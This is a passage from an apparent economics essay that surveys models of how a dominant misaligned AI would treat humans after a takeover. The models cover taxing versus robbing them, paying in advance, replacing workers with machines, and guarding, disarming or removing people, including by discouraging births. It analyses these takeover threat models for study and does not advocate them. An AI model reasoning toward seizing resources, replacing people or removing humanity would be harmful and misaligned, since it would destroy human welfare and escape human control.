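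The warning is sound for an AI that is already dominant, but short-sighted aims are meant to make an AI less likely to become dominant, since taking over the world is presumably a long project with most of its rewards at the end. Whether the training backfires depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover compared with how much worse it makes one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the share of human wealth lost in a takeover from 40 per cent to all of it. The expected loss falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. If the training cut the chance only to 8 per cent, the expected loss would double. Thompson's model starts after the takeover, so we can't use it to judge which case is more realistic.

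### Could the AI bind its own hands?

Fear of seizure would discourage investment under a dominant AI, as it did under Olson's autocrats. Thompson suggests that the AI might limit itself, as some human rulers did, with a fixed tax schedule, a hard cap on its share or a requirement of due process before it takes anything. If the AI took 40 per cent of an output of 100, it would collect 40. If a promise never to take more than 30 per cent led people to produce 160, it would collect 48.

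No judge could enforce the AI's promise, just as none could hold Olson's autocrats to theirs. Perhaps the AI could rewrite itself so that it couldn't break its word, but people would need a way to check that it had done so and couldn't undo the change. Thompson doesn't explain how the commitment would become credible. And an AI that could raise production by watching people more closely might lose less by doing that than by limiting itself.

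### The AI has only one chance to take

The fourth game removes the future income that restrained the AI in the third game. Thompson gives the example of many superintelligences that each have only a tenuous claim to the zinc people hold. None of them can count on being there next year, so each would seem to have the incentives of a roving bandit.

People now move first. They can produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. If there is a surplus, the AI takes it all. If there isn't, the AI can steal the little there is, ignore people and do something else, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. Suppose stealing is worth 10 to the AI, ignoring people 20, and receiving the zinc it paid for 30. It has to wait for the zinc, so it discounts the 30 by a factor β. It pays in advance if 30β is at least 20, which means a β of at least 2/3, and otherwise it leaves people alone.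 As Thompson puts it, the AI "cannot take that which does not yet exist", so people, knowing all this, produce no surplus until somebody pays for it.

In the third game, the AI preferred taking what was left after a theft to trading, but here it prefers trading. Thompson's reason is that stealing uses energy, computing power and attention, which the AI would gain more by using elsewhere when there is so little to steal. That is plausible for zinc that nobody has dug up yet, but if taking people's subsistence stocks were worth more to the AI than trade, it would take them.

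Thompson adapted this game from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of real traders in west central Africa. It uses the reports of about 20 European travellers, mostly from the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of typically 70 or 80 people came from the coast to remote villages for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They had more guns than the villagers and could easily leave with whatever they stole. The villagers protected themselves by not tapping rubber or hunting elephants until a caravan had paid for the goods. One traveller wrote that the traders then had to wait "months and years" for delivery. Despite the threat of robbery, there was a lot of trade, and exports from the interior through Angola reached nearly 4 million dollars a year by the end of the century.

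Two features of the African trade might not carry over to AI. The caravans paid in goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which villagers used up quickly, so a caravan that came back for its ivory couldn't also take back the payment. An AI that paid people in machines, money or legal title to land could easily take these back later. Another caravan might have stolen the ivory before the lender came to collect it. Leeson thinks this was uncommon, partly because other caravans didn't know when the goods would be ready and partly because lenders had reason to protect the villagers who owed them goods. Rival superintelligences would probably know exactly when the zinc was ready, so the first reason wouldn't apply to them.

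### Would people have to refuse together?

Thompson treats humanity as a single player, and Leeson treats each village as one, so neither model shows whether refusing to produce a surplus requires collective discipline. It doesn't in the simplest case, where the AI is certain to take any surplus. Each person then gains nothing by producing more than they need to subsist, so they do best to stop there whatever the others do.

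The villagers' problem gets harder if the AI raids only when there is enough to make a raid worthwhile. Suppose that raiding a village uses up 20 units of the AI's resources, and that a hundred villagers living at subsistence have stocks worth 10 units in total. A villager who stores 1 more unit brings the total to 11, which is still not worth a raid, so he keeps it. The others have the same reason to store more, and once they have added more than 10 units between them, the AI raids everyone. Here the villagers do need to restrain one another. They wouldn't need to if the AI could raid single households using few resources, because each person's surplus would then put only that person at risk.

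Getting a good price takes discipline in either case. Leeson observes that a caravan with a local monopoly could pay producers barely more than they would have had at subsistence. Some villagers did much better, apparently because traders competed for their goods, and one traveller complained that people who had plenty of cloth from the coast asked more than he could afford. A dominant AI would be the only buyer. Any one person would accept an advance that was slightly better than nothing, and the AI would lose very little if one person refused. Thompson nevertheless assumes that people receive the full value of ordinary trade when the AI pays in advance, which seems much too generous if there is only one AI to trade with.

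The villages Leeson describes had headmen who controlled access to the producers and often demanded tribute before a caravan could trade with anyone. Humanity has no equivalent, though a government might try to fill that role if the AI let it.

The order of the games is also odd. If people can withhold their work from an AI that visits once, they could presumably withhold it from one that rules them permanently, but the third game doesn't let them. One reason might be that a permanent ruler can force them to work. The fourth game leaves out force as well, since the AI can steal, trade or leave but can't make anybody dig. In Leeson's account, however, traders sometimes took people. When a chief could not repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani seized ten men and ten goats.

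### What if the AI wants the land?

Advance payment protects only things that people have not made yet. The villagers Leeson studied could leave rubber in the forest, but they couldn't make themselves or their cattle unavailable, so credit was a poor defence against caravans that wanted slaves or livestock. Leeson finds few mentions of advance payment in the first half of the century and many in the second, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola and traders had turned to ivory, rubber and wax. The shortage of earlier mentions is fairly weak evidence because most of the travellers wrote in the later period, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

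Land is like the cattle. If a dominant AI wants fields for solar panels or sites for factories, people can't threaten not to produce them. In the fourth game, what the AI can take from people living at subsistence is then worth a great deal, perhaps more than anything they could sell it, and it takes the land even if they have no surplus. The third game also changes, because stealing land doesn't reduce next year's supply, so the AI loses nothing later by taking it now.

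Even zinc is partly a case of this kind, because the ore occurs naturally and people only dig it up and refine it. An AI with its own mining machines would still want the ore but wouldn't need the miners.

### Extinction and slavery

The worst outcome in any of the four games is confiscation. After the AI in the third game steals everything, people still produce s in every later period, and the AI never has the option of killing them or replacing them with machines. Thompson's claim that humanity avoids catastrophe means that the AI doesn't take everything people produce. Most writers on AI risk are concerned with something worse. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, a sufficiently powerful AI whose goals conflict with human well-being leads to extinction.

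Thompson leaves extinction out of the games by assuming that the AI always wants what people make. The brief defence is that even an AI better than people at producing zinc might prefer to spend its computing power on interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to them. Whether this argument from comparative advantage holds depends on how many resources it would take to support people and how many to replace them.

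Thompson's treatment of slavery follows from the third game. An AI that owned people would be a "rational slave-owner" and would give them food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract from them over time. It would avoid torture that reduced output. Thompson calls this a shield against "gratuitous cruelty", but by the same reasoning the AI would have cause to use any cruelty that raised output, and to withhold education if educated slaves were harder to control. Slavery is also a way around the problem in the fourth game, since an owner can try to compel the future work that free people would withhold.

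### Bribing an AI that needs nothing

A self-sufficient AI would have no interest in people's zinc but might still harm people as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that when one party's activity harms another, the two can bargain to an efficient outcome if the costs of bargaining are low enough. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

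They would also need something to offer the AI in exchange for stopping the pollution. If the AI is self-sufficient, people have little that it wants, and being more eager to trade doesn't give them more to offer. If they do have something it wants, a dominant AI can take it and keep polluting. Even if the AI agreed to a trade, nobody could enforce the agreement once it had received what it wanted. It might even learn to threaten more pollution to get more from people.

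*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more formal version of such a bargain. A market mechanism adds up what each possible action is worth to everyone it affects and chooses the action with the highest total. As a paperclip maximiser uses up more of the environment, other agents value stopping it more highly, and eventually the mechanism stops it. The argument assumes that the agents are on "a more-or-less level playing field" and have to take one another's welfare into account, but a dominant AI would not have to accept the mechanism's decision.

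People would also have to agree on who pays. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, noted that people first decide whether to join a bargain, and only those who join then negotiate. Someone who stays out of a deal to clean the air still gets to breathe the cleaner air. In their model, the outcome can be anything from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small costs of bargaining can upset the efficient one. Hong and Lim (2016) tested the theory in experiments and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, especially when the groups were larger. So people might manage to raise the money, but it would be harder to get an AI that needs nothing from them to accept it and keep its side of the deal.

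### An AI that fears its own helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans had earlier given a different reason why a paperclip maximiser might not take everything. He starts from what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can seize the resources of anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources ends up with all of them. But a newly built paperclip AI has no special ability to seize things, so Gans asks how it would acquire that ability.

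The argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power over others requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a helper that soon became stronger than itself. The helper would use every available resource, including the paperclip AI's own, to get more power. This would leave the paperclip AI with no paperclips, so it never switches the helper on. It has the same trouble controlling a more powerful agent that people have controlling AI. It still employs research AIs, because these can't seize anything, and it gets its zinc through voluntary trade. In this model, building the paperclip AI leaves people no worse off.

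Gans argues that even a helper designed to hand everything over to the paperclip AI would keep some resources back to gather more, because it could never be quite sure it had gathered enough power. Gans is more worried by the objection that an AI needs no helper if it can learn to seize resources without becoming a different agent, and can keep its original goal as it learns. The argument would then fail, and Gans says that the paper cannot settle whether this is possible. An AI might also make copies of itself, which would start out with the same goal.

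Thompson deliberately takes the harder case and assumes a superintelligence strong enough to control any AIs that work for it. This is also the right assumption for a dominant AI, which already has the power that Gans's paperclip AI avoids creating. Gans's argument is about whether such an AI would arise, and it covers only one route. A paperclip AI may have good reason not to build a power-seeking machine, but a government or company that underestimated the danger could build one directly.

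## When human workers can be replaced: economic models

In Thompson's games, the AI can tax people, rob them or trade with them, but it can't do their work. An AI that could do their work could also take what people own and produce everything without them.

### Comparative advantage and upkeep

People who expect machines to keep needing human workers often appeal to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in the early nineteenth century. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains depend on differences in how much of one good each party gives up to make another.

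A short online post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example measured in energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is far better at both, but it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. So the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

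The trade saves the AI 10 joules. If it could take the person's 10,000 joules instead, it would gain a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. The theory leaves this possibility out because it compares trading with not trading and assumes that neither party can take the other's resources.

It also treats workers as if they needed no upkeep. Suppose a miner digs up zinc worth 30 a year to the AI, after subtracting everything he consumes. The AI loses 20 a year by keeping him if the field that feeds him could instead power machines that yield 50 a year, but gains 10 if those machines would yield only 20. Comparing the miner's skill with that of other miners, or even with the AI's own, is not enough to show whether the AI gains by keeping him.

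A rough calculation suggests that this test could be hard to pass. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At ten million joules of sunlight per square metre a day, solar panels covering that land and capturing a fifth of the energy would produce about 46 kilowatts. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Watt for watt, a person would have to be more than 400 times as useful to the AI as its machines. That seems impossible for lifting and carrying, but perhaps not for work that takes a lot of thought.

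### Sunlight and better trading partners

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the whole planet in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues that the abundance of other resources in the solar system would not lead superintelligences to leave Earth alone. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand over the money.

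Having something to sell is not enough either. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than 77 dollars and still refuse to pay that much, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. To keep its sunlight through trade, Earth would have to turn it into more of what the AI wants than the AI could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if we could. He also points out that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

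To earn their keep, people would have to add at least as much to the AI's income as it could get by using Earth's sunlight itself. That is only one part in 2.2 billion of its income, but the test gets no easier as the AI gets richer. Because the fraction is so small, even a slight concern for people could save them, though a misaligned AI doesn't have even that. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about us could spare the energy to keep us alive, and estimates that all our bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts.

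His argument also assumes that the AI will always have a use for more energy. An AI that was satisfied with a few power stations might not bother to take ours. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies would regard such an unambitious system as a failure and build another. This is a reason to expect companies to build ambitious AIs, but it doesn't prove that the AI that ends up dominant will be one of them.

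*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) points out another gap in the argument from trade. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any work people can.) The argument assumes that AIs would be unable or unwilling to eliminate people and replace them with "a better trading partner". People already do something similar when they clear a forest of species with little economic value to make room for houses. On this view, we would have to be more useful to an AI than any worker it could build and run with the resources we use, not just useful because it is busy with other things.

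Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss a more hopeful idea from the economist Robin Hanson, that humanity might "retire". Younger people don't band together to seize the wealth of the old, who no longer produce anything, though they could, and perhaps AIs would respect our property in the same way. But old people have courts and families to protect them, and younger people expect to be old one day. A dominant AI would have no such reasons for restraint. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that AIs could ruin people without breaking any property law, by talking them into bad trades or selling them addictive products.

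### Would the AI have better uses for its computers?

A common reply is that even a superintelligence has limited computing power, and will leave some work to people so that it can use its computers for more valuable work. Thompson relies on this reply in suggesting that an AI might prefer interstellar engineering to making zinc. Suppose the AI has 1,000 computers, each earning it 10 a year in engineering, and would need five of them to do one miner's job. Moving those five to the mine would lose the AI 50 a year, so the miner is worth up to 50 a year to it, even if the AI is much better at mining than he is.

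The reply is correct if the number of computers is fixed. But suppose the AI could use the miner's upkeep to run more of them. If it could run ten more, five could do his job while the other five worked on engineering, and the AI would gain 50 a year, less what it spent building them. If it could run only three more, replacing him would take two computers away from engineering and lose the AI 20 a year. The more valuable the other uses for computers are, the more the AI will want additional computers and the land and energy to run them.

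So the reply holds when people live on things that machines can't use, when new machines are slow or expensive to build, or when a machine needs more resources than a person to do the same work. The last condition might have been true quite recently. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. A leading AI chip in 2023 performed about 10^15 operations a second and used roughly a kilowatt, including cooling. The 46 kilowatts from one person's share of cropland would have run enough chips to match between a twentieth of a brain and about five brains, depending on the estimate.

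That range is too wide to settle the question, and counting operations is a crude way to measure useful thought. But the comparison is becoming less favorable to human workers. *Economic impact of AI*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Computing power is still scarce, however. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable AI agents at once, far fewer than the world's billions of workers. The same memory could run billions of agents based on more efficient models. An AI that took control in the next few years would probably need a lot of human help at first, and how long it needed that help would be important to its subjects.

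### A patient AI that builds replacements

The following illustration, which is not Thompson's, adds machines and new numbers to Thompson's third game. As before, the AI can tax people for 40 a year, or seize everything for 100 and get 10 a year afterwards. Now it can also seize everything for 100 and, a year later, pay 200 for machines that yield 45 that year and every year after. The machines use the same ore and land as the people, so an AI that buys them gets nothing more from people after the first year.

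If K is the replacement cost and M is what the machines yield each year, this third option is worth

S + δ(M / (1 − δ) − K)

With these numbers, the AI's choice depends on its discount factor as follows.

| Discount factor δ | Tax people | Seize everything | Seize everything and replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 325 |
| 0.98 | 2,000 | 590 | 2,109 |

As in the game without machines, the AI steals when δ is below about 0.67. It taxes when δ is between 0.67 and about 0.96. Above that, it confiscates everything and replaces people with machines.

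Suppose human workers yield an AI 40 a year, and replacing them with machines that yield 45 a year would cost 200 up front. An impatient AI won't pay 200 for income that arrives later. A very patient one will, because a single payment matters little compared with an endless stream of extra income. If the machines yielded only 39, the AI wouldn't replace anyone, however patient it was. Patience therefore protects people only while the AI can't build machines that yield more than they do, and after that, greater patience makes replacement more attractive.

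A discount factor of 0.96 corresponds to an interest rate of about 4 per cent a year, and an AI that cared about the distant future would probably discount it at a lower rate. Such an AI's patience, which Thompson counts in humanity's favour, could therefore lead it to replace us.

Security of rule has the same effect as patience. A ruler with a δ of 0.98 and a 5 per cent risk of losing power each year has an effective discount factor of about 0.93, so it taxes people rather than replacing them. If it becomes completely secure, it replaces them. Once a good enough substitute for people exists, Olson's two conditions for good behaviour, patience and security, both give a ruler more reason to replace its subjects.

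Cheaper machines also narrow the range of discount factors at which the AI prefers taxing. If the price of a machine falls from 200 to 150, the upper limit drops from about 0.96 to 0.94. If the price falls below about 99, the range disappears. Mining machines need steel and motors as well as computing power, so they probably won't become cheaper as fast as AI itself.

An AI that expects machines to get cheaper may delay replacing people. Suppose its δ is 0.98 and it knows that machines ordered a year later will cost 50 instead of 200. Replacing people immediately is worth 2,109, but taxing them for one more year and then replacing them is worth about 2,251. During that year, the AI would look like a stationary bandit who planned to stay, so its subjects could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once machines were cheaper.

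### What happens to wages

Several economists have modelled how AI that can do human work would affect wages. Their models assume markets and secure property, with no dominant AI, but the wages in them still indicate how much a dominant AI would lose if it lost its workers, even though it wouldn't have to pay them. This is because a person's wage in a competitive market equals the value that one more worker adds to output. A ruler who could take all of that value would gain at most that much by keeping the person, before subtracting upkeep.

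*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, some of which take much more computing power than others. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing power first. This crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. But because production requires a mixture of tasks, adding more machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

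| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over about 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, never all of them | Rise about as fast as output, which grows by some 2 per cent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
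| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks at once, with many hard ones left over | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

After wages collapse, a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same job. In the 20-year scenario, the economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, but wages no longer grow with it. A country's economy can therefore boom while its ruler gains very little from any one worker.

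The outlook is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource, accounting for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. This happens even though some tasks always remain for people, because the fixed supply limits how many machines are worth building, so investment falls behind automation.

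They also find a more hopeful case, in which AI speeds up research so much that wages rise again after a collapse. They didn't model this together with the fixed resource, and they expect that fixed resources would eventually hold back both production and research.

Looking further ahead, Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. The amount of "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same while everything else expands. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may be left to people, because so many can do it that their pay is too low for automation to be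 worthwhile.

In the simplest case, where machines do every kind of work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the total computing power available, H is the computing power needed to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A person's wage is A multiplied by the computing power needed to do that person's work. If one unit of computing power produces 2 units of output, and replacing a translator would take 30 units of computing power, the translator earns 60 units of output, however rich the economy becomes.

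This is a precise version of the reply about better uses for computers, and Restrepo uses it to show that wages don't fall to zero. But the formula also implies that the human share of output, H / (Q + H), approaches zero. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed". He cites an estimate that computing power could reach 10^54 operations a second in the very long run. Eight billion brains, at the highest estimate of a brain's computing power, would add about one part in 10^26 to that.

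Even if an AI collected half of all output, losing every human worker would then barely reduce its income. It could still gain a little from each worker if people used no resources that machines could use. This is the case in Restrepo's model, where human labour is available in a fixed amount and requires no upkeep.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the result fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy, and notes that combined income from wages and natural resources would still rise, which helps people as long as they own the resources. But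 a dominant AI could take the resources and close the zone.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concentrates on those scarce resources. Writing for Epoch AI, he uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. (K here is not the replacement cost used earlier.) The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour.

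Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 per cent. If it multiplies capital by a thousand as well, wages fall by only half, and doubling the technology's productivity would restore them. Barnett thinks that better technology could raise wages for many years. But technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the fixed supply of land and energy pushes wages down.

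Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labour became scarce again. With AI workers, the lower limit on wages is the cost of the energy needed to run an AI, which may be much less than a person needs to live on. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100 years, though the mechanism doesn't depend on these guesses. He also argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low, so even if there is always useful work for people to do, it may not pay enough to feed them.

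Barnett says he is predicting wages, not starvation, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity. A misaligned dominant AI would have no reason to provide any of these. In a market, a person whose wage is below subsistence needs another source of income. Under such an AI, that person would yield less than their upkeep, which is the point at which the rancher stops keeping the animal.

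### Living on property instead of wages

If wages collapse while output grows, the remaining income goes to whoever owns the machines. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by the company Mechanize, argues that full automation will probably leave most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income and people could live very well on investments.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree that income would shift to capital but worry about who would receive it. At present a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Robots that could use the hammers would end this. Capital's share of income, which has ranged between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would approach 100 per cent. About 42 per cent of Americans own no stocks, and those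 who started out richest and saved the most would eventually own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

Under a dominant AI, none of this income is secure, because taxes, pensions and shares all depend on institutions that the AI can overrule. The AI would also have less reason than Olson's bandit to leave property alone, since an automated factory would keep running after the AI seized it, and the AI could build more factories without anyone's savings.

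Being rich could make people less safe. Suppose people in Thompson's original game owned so much that seizing it all was worth 300 instead of 100, while the other payoffs stayed the same. The AI would then need a discount factor of about 0.9, up from 0.67, to prefer taxing people over seizing everything. Automation could have this effect by increasing what people own without increasing what their work adds.

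Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep political power even if production no longer needed them, because power may also come from "being sufficient for destruction". The threat of destruction could matter to a government or a group of billionaires. By definition, nobody can punish a dominant AI, but people might still be able to damage things it relies on. That would give it an interest in stability rather than in what people produce.

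### Work that still needs people

All of this would change if some essential work remained that only people could do, because more machines would then make people more valuable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a near-term example. In its most extreme scenario, the US economy is 32 per cent larger by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

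Human labor may stay valuable for longer in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are often hard for machines. It gives physical tasks their own automation costs in Restrepo's model and concludes that if those costs stay high enough, people keep a share of total income even with unlimited computing power. A dominant AI in that position would have a stake in keeping people alive and fit. It would have less reason to keep them free or educated, because physical work is often easier to supervise than mental work.

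*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed". It argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people verify what AI systems have done. People would also decide what AI should aim for and take legal responsibility for the results. These jobs could be valuable in an economy that serves people. But a misaligned AI doesn't need anyone to check that its work meets human wishes, and because no court has power over it, it doesn't need anyone to accept liability. It might want someone to catch its technical mistakes, but people would be useful only if they noticed errors that it and its other systems missed.

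When human work is the bottleneck, the AI also has a strong incentive to find a way for machines to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of output takes one unit of machine work and one of human work, and that 1,000 units of machine work are available but only 100 of human work. Output is 100, and 900 units of machine work go unused. Losing a tenth of the people would reduce output by a tenth, so the AI has good reason to look after them. If it then finds a way for machines to do the human part, output rises to 550. People now account for only 50 of that, because machines alone could produce 500. The AI had the most to gain from this discovery when it needed people most.

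How long people stay protected therefore depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate. If machines can never do some task, protection could last indefinitely, at least for the people who can do it. Korinek and Suh consider workers with different levels of skill and find that a shrinking minority could earn ever higher wages while wages for everyone else collapse. A dominant AI might likewise have reason to look after a few thousand specialists but no one else.

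Other work may survive because people want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic jobs" and show that reserving enough of them for people could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The economy would give up more and more of the output that full automation would have made possible, eventually almost all of it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the related idea that a "relational sector" might stay scarce after machines become good at everything else.

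Demand of this kind comes from other people. Somebody who wants a human priest will pay for one, but an AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from a sermon unless it helps the congregation produce more material for paperclips. The AI could tax the priest, but if people have no other work and trade sermons and songs with each other, it would collect little that it can use. It would also have no reason to limit automation to protect wages.

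A dominant AI would not need people as customers either. Businesses today depend on people who can afford to buy things, but in a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Mines could supply factories that made more mining machines, with any surplus going toward the AI's goals.

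A dominant AI would value human-made things for their own sake only if its aims happened to include them. For example, an AI that wanted as much human-written text as possible would need people to write it, because text written by machines would not count. It would care how those people lived only if that affected how much they wrote.

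## Whether a stake in stability would protect people

An AI that had no use for human work would still want stability, because its computers would need steady power and its chip factories would need regular deliveries, and a war could cut off both. People might live safely enough under an AI that only wanted to avoid disruption, just as a king who keeps the peace for his own sake also gives his subjects peace. Whether they would depends on how far the AI's needs overlap with theirs and on whether it sees people as a source of disruption.

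### What machines and people both need

| Condition | Value to a dominant AI | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from war and sabotage | Protects its equipment | Protects their lives and homes |
| A stable power grid | Runs its computers and factories | Runs water pumps, hospitals and heating |
| A supply of chips | Replaces and adds computers | Useful, but people lived without chips until recently |
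| Breathable air | Very little, since oxygen and damp corrode metal | They die within minutes without it |
| Farmland and fresh water | Building sites and cooling | Food and drink |
| A mild climate | Slightly cheaper cooling | Harvests, and survival outdoors |

Peace is the clearest case where an AI's interests overlap with people's, because a patrol that keeps saboteurs away from a substation also makes the street beside it safer. Their interests in electricity overlap less than they seem to, because everyone connected to a grid gains when it is stable, but two users can't consume the same kilowatt-hour. During a shortage, grid operators already cut off some customers to keep the rest of the network running, and an AI could keep its grid stable by cutting off homes first.

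An AI's needs hardly overlap with people's when it comes to food, air and climate, because it could do without air or a harvest. A human ruler has the same kind of body as his subjects, so he needs these things as much as they do. He can escape some shared dangers, for instance by moving to a summer palace in the hills, but he still has to eat and breathe. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849, and years of planning for new sewers followed without enough money to build them. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament on its bank, and members passed a law to fund the sewers within 18 days.

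*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose these things even without a hostile ruler. As AI businesses earn more of the world's income, they outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms then stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because human customers no longer spend enough to make it worthwhile. Necessities might become unaffordable even while the economy boomed.

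More energy would not necessarily solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI short of energy might help to build fusion reactors, after which it would have less reason to compete with people for energy. But nearly all the energy its machines used on Earth would end up as heat. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts. Using about a hundred times as much, from fusion or any other source that adds heat to the planet, would cause as much warming as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, or some 3 degrees Celsius. If energy use grew by 18 per cent a year, as output does in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, it would reach that level in about 28 years. Computer chips routinely run at 60 degrees or more, so the AI might accept a hotter planet and pay a little more for cooling.

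### People as a source of disorder

Order protects people from one another but not from the ruler who enforces it. A dominant AI could well regard people as the most likely source of disorder, since its machines would presumably obey it and people might not. People could cut cables or set fire to warehouses. They could also build another AI, which might be the only thing on Earth able to threaten the first. Even an AI that otherwise left people alone would therefore have a reason to keep them away from advanced chips.

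A ruler who wants quiet can keep people content enough not to cause trouble, watch and disarm them so that they can't, or get rid of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people produce nothing the AI wants. Keeping them content takes 9 units of resources a year, guarding them takes 4 units a year, and removing them takes 60 units once, including whatever they destroy in the process. If the AI has a discount factor of 0.9, guarding them forever is equivalent to using 40 units now, so it guards them. With a discount factor of 0.98, guarding them is equivalent to using 200 units now, so it removes them. A more patient AI is therefore more dangerous to people here, as it was when it could buy machines to replace them.

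Keeping people content is the AI's cheapest option only if it costs very little. Machines might make food and entertainment so cheaply that keeping everyone content cost 1 a year. An AI with a discount factor of 0.98 would value that continuing expense at 50 and keep people content. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would value the expense at 100 and still remove them. These figures leave out any use the AI has for people's land, which would make removal more attractive.

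An AI in no hurry could remove humanity without killing anyone, by discouraging births and waiting, and people might never feel they had to fight. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would become about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

The consequences for those alive would depend greatly on how the AI kept society stable. People whom the AI kept content might live well, though some easy ways to keep people content are unattractive. Kulveit and colleagues mention absorbing virtual worlds and drugs that keep people in pleasant states of mind, both of which could be plentiful while land and energy were scarce. People under guard might suffer less crime than anyone does today, but they could do nothing if the AI later halved their rations. Measures of stability would miss much of the difference between living in a well-run country and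 living in a well-run prison.

### When both sides can hurt each other

Removing people is less attractive to an AI that might lose the fight. Salib and Goldstein's conflict game models this case. The table lists the AI's payoff first and humanity's second.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

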